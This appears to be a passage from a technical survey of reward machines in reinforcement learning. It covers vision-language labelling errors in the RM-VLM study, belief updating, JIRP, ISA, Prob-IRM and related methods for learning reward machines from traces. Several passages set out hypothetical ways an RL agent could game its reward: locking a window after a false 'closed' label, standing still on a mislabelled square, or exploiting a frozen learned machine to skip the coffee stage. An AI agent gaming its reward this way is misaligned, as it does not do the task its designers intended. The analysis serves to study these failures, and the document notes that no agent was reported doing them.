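The study's most important limit is that it doesn't show what an agent does when its machine is wrong. Parac and Ardon trained every policy on propositions and machines written by an expert, and none on the 33 machines that failed with the single prompt. The success rates below are for agents with a correct machine but unreliable labels.

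### Errors in reading the images

To label a recording, Gemma answers a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as "Is the drawer open?", after seeing one example where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Its precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right, and its recall is the share of true cases it finds.

| Proposition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All GeoGrid propositions | 94.5% | 98.9% |
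| All MiniWorld-Pickup propositions | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Cube in drawer | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Window unlocked | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Drawer open | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window open | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Gemma's answers about the window are close to guesswork. In 1,000 typical frames, the window is open in about 361. Gemma reports it open in about 340, and only about 146 of those reports are correct. Its overall accuracy was 59 per cent, while always answering "not open" would have given 64 per cent.

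These mistakes are probably systematic. Querying a large model at every step is slow, so RM-VLM uses a small network trained to copy Gemma's labels. On GeoGrid, the copy was almost perfect, which suggests that Gemma's mistakes there were scattered and averaged out in training. On "window open", the copy's precision was only 41.4 per cent, probably because a small network can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule. The question counts a window as open only if it is fully open, so half-open windows may have caused some of the errors, but the study doesn't break them down.

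In the Close+Lock task, the agent has to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. Agents succeeded 53 per cent of the time with Gemma's labels and 97 per cent with true labels. This is the only task that depends on recognising a closed drawer and window. Gemma fails to label the window as open in about 60 per cent of the frames where it is open, and the machine then treats it as closed.

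The environment lets the agent lock a window that is still open, so an agent could leave the window open, wait for a false "closed" label and press the button. The machine would be correct, but the trace of labels would look like a success even though the window was still open.

There is no evidence that any agent did this, and one result counts against it. A second learning algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, reached 92 per cent on Close+Lock from the same image-based rewards, so those rewards must have favoured closing the window strongly enough for that algorithm to learn it. Flow Q-Learning did worse than the first algorithm on both cube tasks, so neither algorithm was better on every task.

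The experiments also gave agents little opportunity to exploit bad labels. On the robot tasks, agents learned from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment, so they could copy and recombine recorded behaviour but couldn't search for a camera angle that produces false labels. Agents explored for themselves only on GeoGrid, where the labels were nearly perfect.

The way they chose which policy to report could also hide exploitation. They tested each agent at intervals during training, kept the version that performed best and measured it again on new episodes. If an agent learned the task and later drifted towards false rewards, the reported result would come from the earlier version. A designer would need a reliable measure of success to select a version this way.

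### Keeping a belief over machine states

A single false label can move a reward machine into the wrong state for the rest of the episode. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief, which gives each machine state a probability. If b(u) is the current belief in state u and L̃ is the set of labels Gemma reports, the new belief in state u′ is proportional to

Σ_u b(u) · Σ_L P(L | u) · [δ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L).

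Here L runs over the sets of propositions that might really be true. P(L | u) is the probability of L when the machine is in state u, before anyone looks at the image. The square bracket equals 1 if L would move the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. P(L̃ | L) is the probability that Gemma would report L̃ if L were true.

Parac and Ardon use the example of a two-state machine whose only task is to reach a red object. The grid has 64 squares and six objects, so the true label set is empty with probability 58/64, and each object has probability 1/64. They assume that Gemma detects a true proposition 90 per cent of the time and outputs a false one 5 per cent of the time. In the example, Gemma outputs only "red" although the agent is on an empty square.

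Every object has both a colour and a shape, so "red" without a shape must contain an error. There are two main explanations:

- The square is empty and "red" is false. This has probability 58/64 · 0.05 · 0.95⁴, about 0.037.
- The agent is on a red object and Gemma missed the shape. This has probability 2/64 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.95³, about 0.002.

Scaling the two values to add up to 1 gives a belief of about 0.94 that the machine is still in its starting state. If Gemma had reported "red" and "circle" together, the belief in success would have been about 0.84. A machine that treated each label as true would have accepted in both cases.

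At each step, the agent receives the change in its expected total reward so far, computed from the belief. If reaching red is worth 1, the agent receives about 0.06 for the false report. Parac and colleagues also compute rewards from beliefs, in a system that learns the machine from noisy labels.

The generated machines also protect against false detections by including preconditions. The drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false "drawer open" has no effect while the machine is in its "locked" state. This works well because Gemma recognises locks far more reliably than open drawers.

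The researchers compared this full belief with two simpler methods on the robot tasks. One takes every label as true. The other, called independent belief updating, keeps probabilities but ignores which propositions can occur together and which can occur in each state.

| Task | Labels taken as true | Independent updating | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
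| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube-in-Drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube+Window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Probabilities alone didn't help, since independent updating never did better than treating the labels as correct. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two simpler methods used machines without the extra "unlocked" states. We can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the belief and how much from the more detailed machine.

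A test on GeoGrid gives a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same machine. The researchers flipped some of the true labels at random. With 2 per cent of labels flipped, agents on the six-object task succeeded 79 per cent of the time with the full belief, 55 per cent when they took labels as true, and never with independent updating. With 5 per cent flipped, the success rate fell to 52 per cent with the full belief and 16 per cent when agents took labels as true.

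### Why repeated errors are harder

Random flips are the kind of error a belief handles best. The formula treats each frame's error as independent of the last, so it counts the same mistake again every time it recurs. In the two-state example, suppose the agent finds an empty square that Gemma always reports as "red". Each frame multiplies the belief in the starting state by about 0.94. After 11 frames the belief in success is about a half, and after 20 it is about 0.7. The agent could collect most of the reward by standing still. (This extends the published example, assuming that the label probabilities are the same in both states, and no one has reported an agent doing it.)

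The robot experiments contained repeated errors of this kind. Gemma processed only every tenth frame, and software filled in the labels for the frames in between, so one wrong answer could affect several frames in a row.

Earlier work on noisy labels describes similar problems. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) uses a mining robot that can't tell gold from iron pyrite. It guesses from its position alone, so its guess about a given square is equally wrong on every visit.

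In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), a cleaning robot waits outside a kitchen, knowing only that each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. If it treats each time step as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t that the dishes have been washed at some point in t steps. After ten steps this is 98 per cent, although the robot has never entered the kitchen and the correct figure is still one in three. In another example, a car would have an incentive to reverse through an intersection, whatever the colour of the light, instead of waiting for green. These are worked examples, but they show how a correct machine can reward the wrong behaviour when the agent's estimate of the machine's state is poor.

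RM-VLM handles part of the kitchen problem because the language model marks each proposition as lasting or momentary. A lasting proposition, such as "the drawer is open", keeps its value until something changes it. The method does not account for errors that last.

It also requires an estimate of Gemma's error rate, which the researchers get from recordings with true labels. On the six-object task, assuming half the real error rate did no harm. Assuming double the real rate made little difference when 2 per cent of labels were wrong, but made the agents fail completely when 5 per cent were wrong.

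### Learning the labels from recordings

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, by Li and colleagues, learns its labelling function from labelled recordings instead of using a pretrained vision-language model. For GeoGrid, they used 5,000 recordings of random movement. For their simulated robot, they used 350 recordings of a person steering the arm through ordinary actions such as opening drawers and lifting boxes. Hand-written code supplied the labels in both cases, though the researchers suggest that human annotators could label the recordings instead. They then trained a small network to predict the labels.

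During training, the system treats the network's predictions as correct and does not maintain a probabilistic belief. This worked well on GeoGrid, where the network was almost always right. When Parac and Ardon repeated the GeoGrid tasks with agents that explored for themselves, labels learned from Gemma led to the same final success as labels learned from the ground truth. They did not make this comparison on the robot tasks, where Gemma's labels were poor.

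Li and colleagues also left the discount factor γ out of the potential-based reward shaping formula because agents learned much better without it. This weakens the formula's theoretical guarantee. Without γ, an agent that reaches a promising position and waits there keeps the credit for it indefinitely.

They plotted each agent's estimated reward beside its reward under the true labels, a check that would have been useful for Close+Lock. The two rose together on every task with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, but diverged on the robot tasks with the network that predicted rewards directly. Parac and Ardon report only true success, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents that failed Close+Lock were still being rewarded.

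## Learning a reward machine from rewarded traces

If an environment already gives rewards, an algorithm can use recorded episodes to infer a reward machine that would have given the same rewards. The agent still gets its rewards from the environment, but it needs the machine as memory because the environment doesn't show which parts of the agent's history the reward depends on.

In 2019, three research groups published methods for learning a reward machine from traces, and all three use much the same loop. The agent acts with the current machine as its memory, and when a new trace conflicts with that machine, the algorithm fits a new machine to all the stored traces. The methods differ in what counts as a conflict and in how they choose among machines that fit. LARL-RM later added a language model's hints to the loop.

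### The smallest machine that fits

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every recorded reward. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their algorithm, JIRP, can use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For each number of states k, JIRP builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits the traces. It tries k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, until a formula has a solution.

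A small example of the coffee task shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent has recorded three traces (leaving out steps on bare floor):

- "coffee, office", a success, with rewards 0 and 1
- "coffee", an unfinished episode, with reward 0
- the empty trace, in which nothing happened

A typical encoding has variables for the machine's state after each recorded prefix, and for the next state and reward that each event produces in each state. With k = 1, every event leads back to the only state, p. The traces require coffee to give 0 in p and office to give 1 in p. These requirements don't conflict, so the solver stops with a machine that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, with or without the coffee.

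The solver had no alternative at this size because a machine with one state has no memory and must give the same reward for every visit to the office. The only successful trace includes coffee, but the machine over-generalised because there is no negative trace to show what happens without it.

Now suppose the agent enters the office without coffee and receives 0. The new trace, "office", requires office to give 0 in p, so the formula for k = 1 no longer has a solution. With k = 2 there is a second state, q, and coffee has to lead from p to q, because otherwise the delivery in the first trace would earn 0. Office then gives 0 in p and 1 in q, so the machine again requires coffee for the reward.

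That single visit repairs the original error, but the four traces still don't determine where office leads from p, where coffee leads from q, what coffee earns in q, or where office leads from q. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, then 16 two-state machines fit the traces equally well. Eight of them move to q after an empty-handed visit to the office, so a second empty-handed visit earns 1. Two more ordinary traces would settle all but the last of these details: "office, office" with rewards 0 and 0, and "coffee, coffee, office" with rewards 0, 0 and 1. Where office leads from q doesn't matter, because the episode ends with the delivery.

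Missing traces can also make a machine too strict. Before the agent's first delivery, every recorded reward is 0, so the smallest machine that fits these traces never gives a reward.

### JIRP in practice

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on a simulated car that has to drive from A to B through a residential area. On ordinary roads, the car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection. On priority roads, it must not stop. It receives a reward of 1 only if it reaches B without breaking these rules. JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, whereas two other methods still received almost no reward after up to two million. One was Q-learning with a list of which events had occurred so far. The traffic rule requires distinguishing one stop from two, which such a list can't do.

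The satisfiability solver is too slow for large problems, so the experiments with JIRP instead used a version of RPNI, a faster algorithm that merges states. RPNI starts with a tree with one state for every recorded prefix. It then merges pairs of states as long as the merged machine still reproduces every recorded reward. On the three coffee traces, it would merge the whole tree into the same faulty one-state machine. Adding the empty-handed visit prevents this, because the merged state would have to give both 0 and 1 for office.

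RPNI doesn't always find the smallest machine, so the proof that JIRP converges no longer applies, although Xu and colleagues report that policies usually still reach the optimum. If the traces contain no example of an event in a given state, the algorithm makes that event lead to a sink state, which the machine never leaves and where the reward is "fixed but arbitrary". A designer should fix it at 0, because with a positive value the agent would receive a reward at every step after a single unfamiliar event.

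To save computation, JIRP fitted new machines only at intervals, every 100 episodes in the car experiment and every 30 in OfficeWorld. A machine that a trace had already contradicted could therefore stay in use for up to 10,000 steps in the car experiment and 30,000 in OfficeWorld. During that time, the agent learned from the observed reward for the machine's current state and from the machine's predicted rewards for all other states, so a wrong prediction could temporarily distort the agent's estimates.

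### Subgoal automata and logic programming

In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) present ISA, a method that fits automata to traces. The automaton must accept successful traces, reject failed ones and do neither for unfinished ones, as in the first section. The unfinished traces matter more here than in JIRP. In the coffee example, the trace "coffee" rules out an automaton that accepts as soon as the agent has coffee, and the empty trace rules out one that accepts at the start. But they don't prevent the over-generalisation. If there is only one state besides the accepting and rejecting ones, the automaton has to stay in that state after coffee and move from there to the accepting state at the office.

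ISA passes the traces to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples and looks for the smallest set that classifies every trace correctly. The rules state when a transition does *not* happen. For the coffee task, two of them are:

- The automaton does not move from u0 to u1 if "coffee" is false.
- The automaton does not move from u0 to u1 if "office" is true.

Together they mean that the transition requires coffee to be true and office to be false. ILASP limits the length of each rule, and this negative form keeps every rule short even when a transition depends on many propositions. A separate transition leads directly from u0 to success if coffee and office are true at the same step.

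In ISA, the automaton also supplies the agent's reward, which is 1 when it enters the accepting state. An agent using the faulty "reach the office" automaton would therefore earn a false reward on its first empty-handed visit. But the agent also observes from the environment whether it has reached the goal, so the same visit shows that the automaton is wrong, and ISA learns a new one.

The researchers tested ISA in OfficeWorld with eight propositions and three tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four marked places in order. It performed about as well as a method that was given correct automata in advance. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result in further environments, including one with continuous states. Early mistakes in the automaton evidently did no lasting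 harm while the agent kept receiving real outcomes from the environment.

The later paper also speeds up the search by discarding duplicate automata, which differ only in how their states are numbered. Four interchangeable states can be numbered in 4! = 24 ways, so without this step the program might examine the same automaton 24 times.

### When the smallest machine remembers too little

JIRP searches only for a machine that outputs the right rewards. This is enough if the agent can see everything else it needs, but many agents can't. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of their 2019 conference paper, illustrates the problem with three rooms joined by a hallway. A button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green room or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can see only the room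 it is in.

The smallest correct reward machine for this task has one state and gives 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. Its rewards are always right, so no trace will contradict it. But an agent in the hallway can't tell from this machine whether it has pressed the button or already found the blue room empty. The same problem occurred in the LARL-RM taxi experiments, where the smallest machine did not record whether the passenger was on board.

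Toro Icarte and colleagues considered choosing the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but that would mean computing a best policy for every candidate. They chose instead the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. Their method minimises

Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. Here u is the machine's state, σ is the set of propositions true at that step, and N(u, σ) is the set of different observations that have ever come next in the recordings. A low score means that the machine's state leaves few possibilities open.

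With the one-state machine, six observations can follow a step in the hallway: the hallway again, the orange room, and the blue or green room with or without a cookie. Each such step adds log 6, about 1.79, to the score. A better machine has four states: "no cookie", "cookie in green or blue", "cookie in green" and "cookie in blue". In the state "cookie in green", the green room can't be empty and the blue room can't contain a cookie, so only four observations can follow a step in the hallway, and the step adds log 4, about 1.39.

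This method also looks for a different kind of conflict, an observation that has never followed the previous one in the machine's current state. When the agent makes such an observation, the method considers fitting a new machine, even if the rewards were as expected. It chooses the machine without using rewards, then gives each transition the average reward recorded for it. If one state covers office visits both with and without coffee, and half of the recorded visits were deliveries, the machine will give a reward of 0.5 for every visit.

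In the experiments, the agent first moved at random for 200,000 steps, and the method then fitted a machine with at most ten states. In the cookie task, the median performance over 30 runs matched that of the optimal policy. Four standard deep-learning methods made little progress, even though three of them had a neural network for memory and the researchers plotted their best results instead of their medians.

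Predicting which observations are possible can still miss information that matters. In another example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, an invisible force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and a button switches the force off. The agent can reach the cookie with the force on, but pressing the button makes this much easier. The score depends only on which events are possible, not how likely they are, so the method may not learn to record whether the force is on.

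Their method and ISA can also shorten traces by removing consecutive repeats, so that ten steps in the hallway count as one. This makes the search much faster, but it loses information when repetition matters. The car in the JIRP experiment must stop exactly once at an intersection. After shortening, one stop and two stops look the same, so no learner could recover that rule.

### Too many states

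A reward machine over-generalises when it treats histories that need different rewards as the same. It overfits when it adds states to fit chance features of the traces, and so separates histories that should be treated as the same.

The prediction score of Toro Icarte and colleagues can lead to overfitting, because it limits the number of states but does not penalise them. Their results appear to show this, although they don't discuss them in these terms. Four states are enough to predict the cookie task as well as possible. With only 1,000 recorded steps, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the best average score from 12.6 to 6.5. With a million steps, it lowered the score only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7. The extra states in the short recordings were probably fitting coincidences, such as the order in which the agent visited the rooms.

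Looking for the smallest machine protects against this as long as the traces are accurate, but a false label can still mislead the learner. Suppose a sensor reports coffee that isn't there, and the agent then passes the mail room, enters the office and earns nothing. The learner has to find a machine that gives 0 for "coffee, mail, office", and it may produce one in which visiting the mail room cancels the coffee. Methods for noisy labels therefore can't require the machine to fit every trace.

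### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also search for small machines, but they learn both a reward machine, which records the history that affects rewards, and a transition machine, which records the history that affects what the agent observes next.

In their example, the agent has to collect a key, enter a locked room, reach the toilet inside, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It earns a reward of 1 for sitting down after it has been to the toilet. If it sits down too early, the episode ends without a reward. The smallest reward machine has two states, for before and after the toilet, and doesn't track the key because the key has no direct effect on the reward. The transition machine tracks whether the agent has the key, because moving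 up from the corridor leads into the locked room only with the key. The agent chooses actions based on its current observation and the states of both machines.

The algorithm learns the transition machine first and adds its state to every recorded observation before learning the reward machine. To see why, suppose the agent earns its reward only for entering the locked room. The same move from the same corridor then earns 1 or 0 depending on the lock. A reward machine learned on its own needs extra states to account for this difference. Once the recorded observations include the transition machine's state, the reward machine needs no memory.

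Both machines come from a merging algorithm based on RPNI. Wu and colleagues compared its running time with that of two earlier methods, one based on hidden Markov models (which infer hidden states from probabilities) and the other on integer programming.

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
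| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

They left out the local search used by Toro Icarte and colleagues because its running time and quality depend on its settings.

On a random 25 × 25 grid, the full method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, with either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. An ordinary Q-learning agent using both machines then learned the optimal policy. When the researchers left out the step that adds the transition machine's state to the observations, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and to 218 with 1,000. The reward machine then also had to account for the environment's locked passages, which would explain some of the extra states, but the drop from 218 to 15 with more data suggests that most of the 218 came from overfitting.

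The method works only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same true state always has the same result. It is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine only if the data also meet a strong condition. Whenever two recorded histories lead to different states of the true machine, the recordings must contain evidence that those states behave differently. The three coffee traces don't meet this condition. The empty trace and "coffee" should lead to different states, but no trace shows a visit to the office without coffee, so the guarantee does not cover the case where the learner drops the coffee requirement.

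### What the convergence proof covers

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP, when it always finds the smallest machine, eventually learns the right rewards with probability 1. The argument has four steps:

- Each new machine fits a trace that its predecessor got wrong, as well as all the older ones, so no machine ever comes back.
- No machine has more states than the true one, as in LARL-RM's proof.
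- Only finitely many machines are that small, so JIRP must at some point stop changing its machine.
- If the final machine were still wrong about some trace the environment allows, a sufficiently short trace would expose the error. An agent that sometimes acts at random would eventually produce that trace, and JIRP would change the machine again.

The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. For OfficeWorld's 108 squares and a machine with four states, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps, while the experiment used episodes of 1,000. The corresponding term in LARL-RM's later lemma, |M| · (|A| + 1)², gives 2,700.

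A more important limit is that the proof guarantees that the learned machine agrees with the true one only on traces that the training environment can produce. In the car experiment, one learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events possible on that map. On a different map, their rewards might differ. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), who infer machines from an expert's behaviour without seeing any rewards, also note in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* that an environment may never trigger some of a machine's transitions.

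### Reusing a frozen machine

This limit does no harm while the agent stays in the training environment and keeps receiving that environment's rewards, but it can become a loophole if a designer freezes the learned machine and uses it as the reward elsewhere.

This happens most simply when learning stops too early. If the designer freezes the reward machine for the coffee task before the agent has ever entered the office without coffee, the machine still gives 1 for reaching the office. If it is then the only reward in another building, it will reward an agent for walking straight to the office. This is the loophole from the first section, where the agent learned to skip the coffee because the shorter walk earned more reward than a proper delivery. As with a generated automaton in LARL-RM, the loop can't correct a machine that supplies the rewards it is checked against.

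Training for longer doesn't always help. If the task is to get coffee and then reach the office, but the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, every trace that reaches the office includes coffee. A reward machine that only checks for reaching the office then gives the right reward on all of these traces. JIRP could train forever without finding a counterexample, and its convergence proof would still hold. If the designer then used the learned reward machine in a building with a second door, the agent could skip the coffee and still be rewarded.

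If the new building still gives its own correct reward, a single empty-handed visit exposes the error. Without that reward, the designer would have to find the missing trace another way, such as by checking what the machine does when the agent goes to the office first.

These buildings are hypothetical, and none of the papers discussed here reports an agent exploiting a learned machine in this way. Their main experiments were unlikely to reveal such exploitation because the agents trained in the same environments that supplied the traces.

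## Prob-IRM: learning a reward machine when the event detector makes mistakes

ISA and JIRP have to fit every recorded trace, including any that contain false labels.

### How one false detection changes the machine

Suppose an agent learning the coffee task has recorded four traces (steps on bare floor left out again):

- "coffee, office", a success
- "coffee", unfinished
- "office", unfinished
- "mail, coffee, office", unfinished, because the coffee was a false detection

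Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require the machine to classify all four traces correctly. With two working states, u0 and u1, only one arrangement does this. The mail room must move the machine from u0 to u1, the state that should mean "has coffee", and coffee must move it from u1 back to u0. The false trace then ends without a reward, as recorded. But the machine also accepts "mail, office", so it rewards an agent that picks up the mail and never fetches coffee.

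The agent's first attempt at this exposes the error because the environment doesn't report a success. The learner now needs a third state, which the agent enters at the mail room and in which the next coffee doesn't count. This machine is too strict, since a real delivery that passes the mail room first gets no reward. When the agent eventually makes such a delivery, the trace is "mail, coffee, office" and the outcome is a success. The false trace has the same labels but a different outcome, so no deterministic machine fits both, and a learner that adds states until every trace fits will never finish.

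### From detections to plausible traces

Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) drops the requirement that the learned reward machine fit every trace. Parać and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and extended it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026.

The method first converts each detection into a probability with Bayes' rule. Take an office with two coffee machines on 108 squares and a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is right is

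(0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the reports are false, because the sensor checks far more empty squares than coffee machines. The experiments measure noise by the probability that a report is true, which the researchers call sensor confidence. By the same formula, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5 per cent of steps. Even that sensor would falsely report coffee at least once in roughly nine out of ten episodes of 500 steps, the maximum length in the coffee task.

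Prob-IRM then draws ten noise-free versions of each recorded trace, randomly setting each proposition to true or false at each step according to its probability. If the agent delivers coffee to the office and the coffee detection has a probability of 0.8, about eight of the ten samples will contain "coffee, office" and two will contain only "office". Those two samples wrongly suggest that reaching the office is enough. The sampling therefore adds contradictions, so the learner must be able to leave some examples unexplained.

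Prob-IRM tolerates errors in the detected events but not in the outcome recorded for an episode. It assumes that the agent knows with certainty whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither, for instance because a person supervises it.

### Length against penalties

ILASP, the program that ISA also uses, looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the machine + penalties of the examples it leaves unexplained.

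Every transition and condition adds to the length. Prob-IRM merges identical samples into one example, whose penalty grows with the number of copies. It also rebalances the penalties so that the groups of successful, failed and unfinished traces carry equal weight.

A calculation with invented counts shows how this deals with the false coffee. Suppose each transition adds 2 to the length and each condition adds 1, as in one of the experiments by Parac and colleagues. Without the ornaments, the intended coffee machine has two transitions with one condition each, so its length is 6. To explain the false trace "mail, coffee, office", ILASP would have to add a transition out of the starting state on "mail and not coffee", which would add 4 to the length. Suppose also that there are 50 unfinished samples with a penalty of 1 each, and two of them are copies of the false trace.

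| Machine | Length | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| With the extra mail transition | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The intended machine wins, and the false detection does no harm.

Now suppose the detector was right. The robot has a single tray, so if it goes to the mail room and collects the mail first, it has no room for the coffee and the delivery fails. The agent has rarely tried this route. The counts and scores are the same as before, so ILASP discards a true failure and keeps a machine that gives a reward for it. ILASP's only evidence is frequency, so it can't distinguish a rare fact from an equally rare mistake. In this example, the failure has to make up more than 8 per cent of the unfinished samples before the extra transition is worth its length.

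The default settings are much more sensitive. The penalties add up to 3,200, or about 1,067 for each group if all three are present. A transition of length 4 is then worth adding once it explains about 0.4 per cent of a group. But Prob-IRM deletes any example with a penalty below 2 before learning starts, so a failure that makes up less than about 0.2 per cent of its group never reaches ILASP. (These percentages follow from the published settings and ignore the extra traces described below.)

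In two of the experiments, the learner missed real structure in the task. When the task was to deliver coffee and mail, total penalties of 100 or 200 produced machines too simple to solve it reliably. When the researchers switched off rebalancing on the coffee task, the first machine captured only the rule about ornaments, because an agent moving at random breaks an ornament more often than it delivers coffee. Rebalancing protects rare outcomes, but not rare causes of common outcomes. If ornaments cause 999 failures in 1,000 and a wet floor causes one, the wet floor still falls below the cut-off.

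Parac and colleagues also construct a noise-free case in which ILASP ignores a true success. The agent has to reach either A or B. The penalties for ignoring these successes add up to 10, and each transition adds 6 to the total that ILASP minimizes. After one visit to each place, each success carries a penalty of 5, so ignoring B adds less to the total than a transition for it would. Further visits to B raise its penalty to 7, and ILASP switches to a machine that accepts only B. ILASP never learns the correct machine, which accepts both, because the smaller of the two penalties can't exceed 5.

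ILASP can switch back and forth like this forever. The researchers consider that unlikely in practice, partly because the number of traces needed for each switch grows exponentially, to about 500 million by the hundredth switch. This is only partly reassuring, because the machine is also wrong between switches. A larger total penalty removes the problem in this example.

### What an agent with a machine stops recording

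Parac and colleagues warn that an agent exploiting its current reward machine stays close to the best paths it knows. It may record one successful route repeatedly and hardly any dead ends, unfinished attempts or alternative routes. An exact learner would still have to fit the few such traces recorded early on. In Prob-IRM, their share of the total penalty shrinks with each new success, until ILASP can ignore them.

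To prevent this, Prob-IRM generates further traces from the existing machine. It lists every path from the starting state to the accepting or rejecting state, takes all the subsequences of each path, and lets the machine classify them. For the intended coffee machine without ornaments, there is one path and the result is:

- "coffee, office", a success
- "coffee", unfinished
- "office", unfinished

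The last of these preserves the coffee requirement even if the agent stopped arriving without coffee long ago. Each generated copy counts a quarter as much as a sampled one. Learning was substantially slower when the researchers left generated traces out of a four-colour task with a sensor confidence of 0.8.

Generated traces can't correct an error that the machine already contains. A machine that is missing the coffee stage has only the path "office", which it generates as a successful trace. The faulty machine fits this example perfectly, while the intended machine would incur a penalty for it. Generated traces therefore favour the machine in use. Prob-IRM also replaces a machine only if the new one scores better, which further favours the existing machine. The experiment shows that generated traces help on balance, but it doesn't measure how much they delay the repair of a bad machine.

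Prob-IRM can correct its machine only from real outcomes. After each episode, it computes an error of −log p, where p is the probability that the machine gave to the actual outcome. It learns a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6. If the machine gives success a probability of 99 per cent and the task is unfinished, the error is about 4.6. If the other episodes had no error, about 13 per cent of episodes would need such a mistake to trigger relearning. The single-tray failure could stay below that level indefinitely if the agent seldom visited the mail room.

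A loophole that earns the agent more reward than the intended behaviour is unlikely to stay rare, though. In Prob-IRM, the learned machine supplies the agent's reward, so the agent has a reason to keep using the loophole, and each use adds a trace that contradicts the machine. Parać and colleagues give a related explanation of why potential-based shaping helped in their experiments. Shaping encourages the agent to act on an incorrect machine, which produces the inconsistent traces sooner.

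Over-restrictive errors are not corrected this way. If the machine has no transition for a second valid route, the agent earns nothing by taking it and will probably stop trying, so the traces will omit the route too. Neither Prob-IRM paper reports an agent exploiting a failure that the learner had discarded, but this argument suggests that a missing route could go uncorrected for longer than that kind of error.

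False detections can even supply evidence that accurate ones would not. In the building where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, a learner can't tell from accurate traces that the coffee matters. Parac and colleagues observe that noise may remove this correlation between coffee and office. For example, if the detector falsely reports "office" early in an unfinished episode, the agent appears in the trace to reach the office without coffee and not complete the task.

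### Results with noisy detectors

The 2026 experiments use OfficeWorld, with five sets of ten random maps, and WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls in a given colour order. The researchers compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with agents given a correct handcrafted reward machine, and with a recurrent network, which has its own memory and uses no reward machine. They tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except that both the coffee and mail sensors were noisy when the agent needed both items. The results are learning curves, which the table describes in words.

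| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | not consistent |
| Coffee and mail | matches the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue | close to the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | much slower |
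| Red before green, blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine | good only without noise | slower, then succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at all levels | fails at all levels | no progress |

Prob-IRM usually took longer than the handcrafted machine because it had to learn its own machine first. The decline on the A-to-D task came from one difficult set of maps. ISA failed the last task even with perfect sensors, so its failure there is not evidence about noise. The researchers attribute this failure to their training set-up, which gave ISA all the conflicting traces at once and made it run out of time.

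In one test on the coffee task with noisy coffee, office and ornament sensors, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine's probability of having finished rises slightly at every step, even when nothing has happened. An episode stops once the combined probability of success and failure reaches a half. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly, so fewer episodes stopped too early. This made it better for training with these sensors, but not necessarily a more accurate description of the task.

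At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and very badly with five. If sampling keeps each required detection with probability 0.8, only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the samples from a successful five-place trace contain all five events. Noise also slows the search. On the A-to-D task, ILASP took a median of 0.2 per cent of the running time with perfect sensors and 20 per cent at a confidence of 0.8, with a maximum of 75 per cent.

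Parać and colleagues had earlier tried a confidence of 0.5 with all three sensors noisy, but those runs did not finish within 24 hours. They put the practical lower limit for three noisy sensors at about 0.75. Gemma's reports of an open drawer or window in the RM-VLM study would fall well below that limit.

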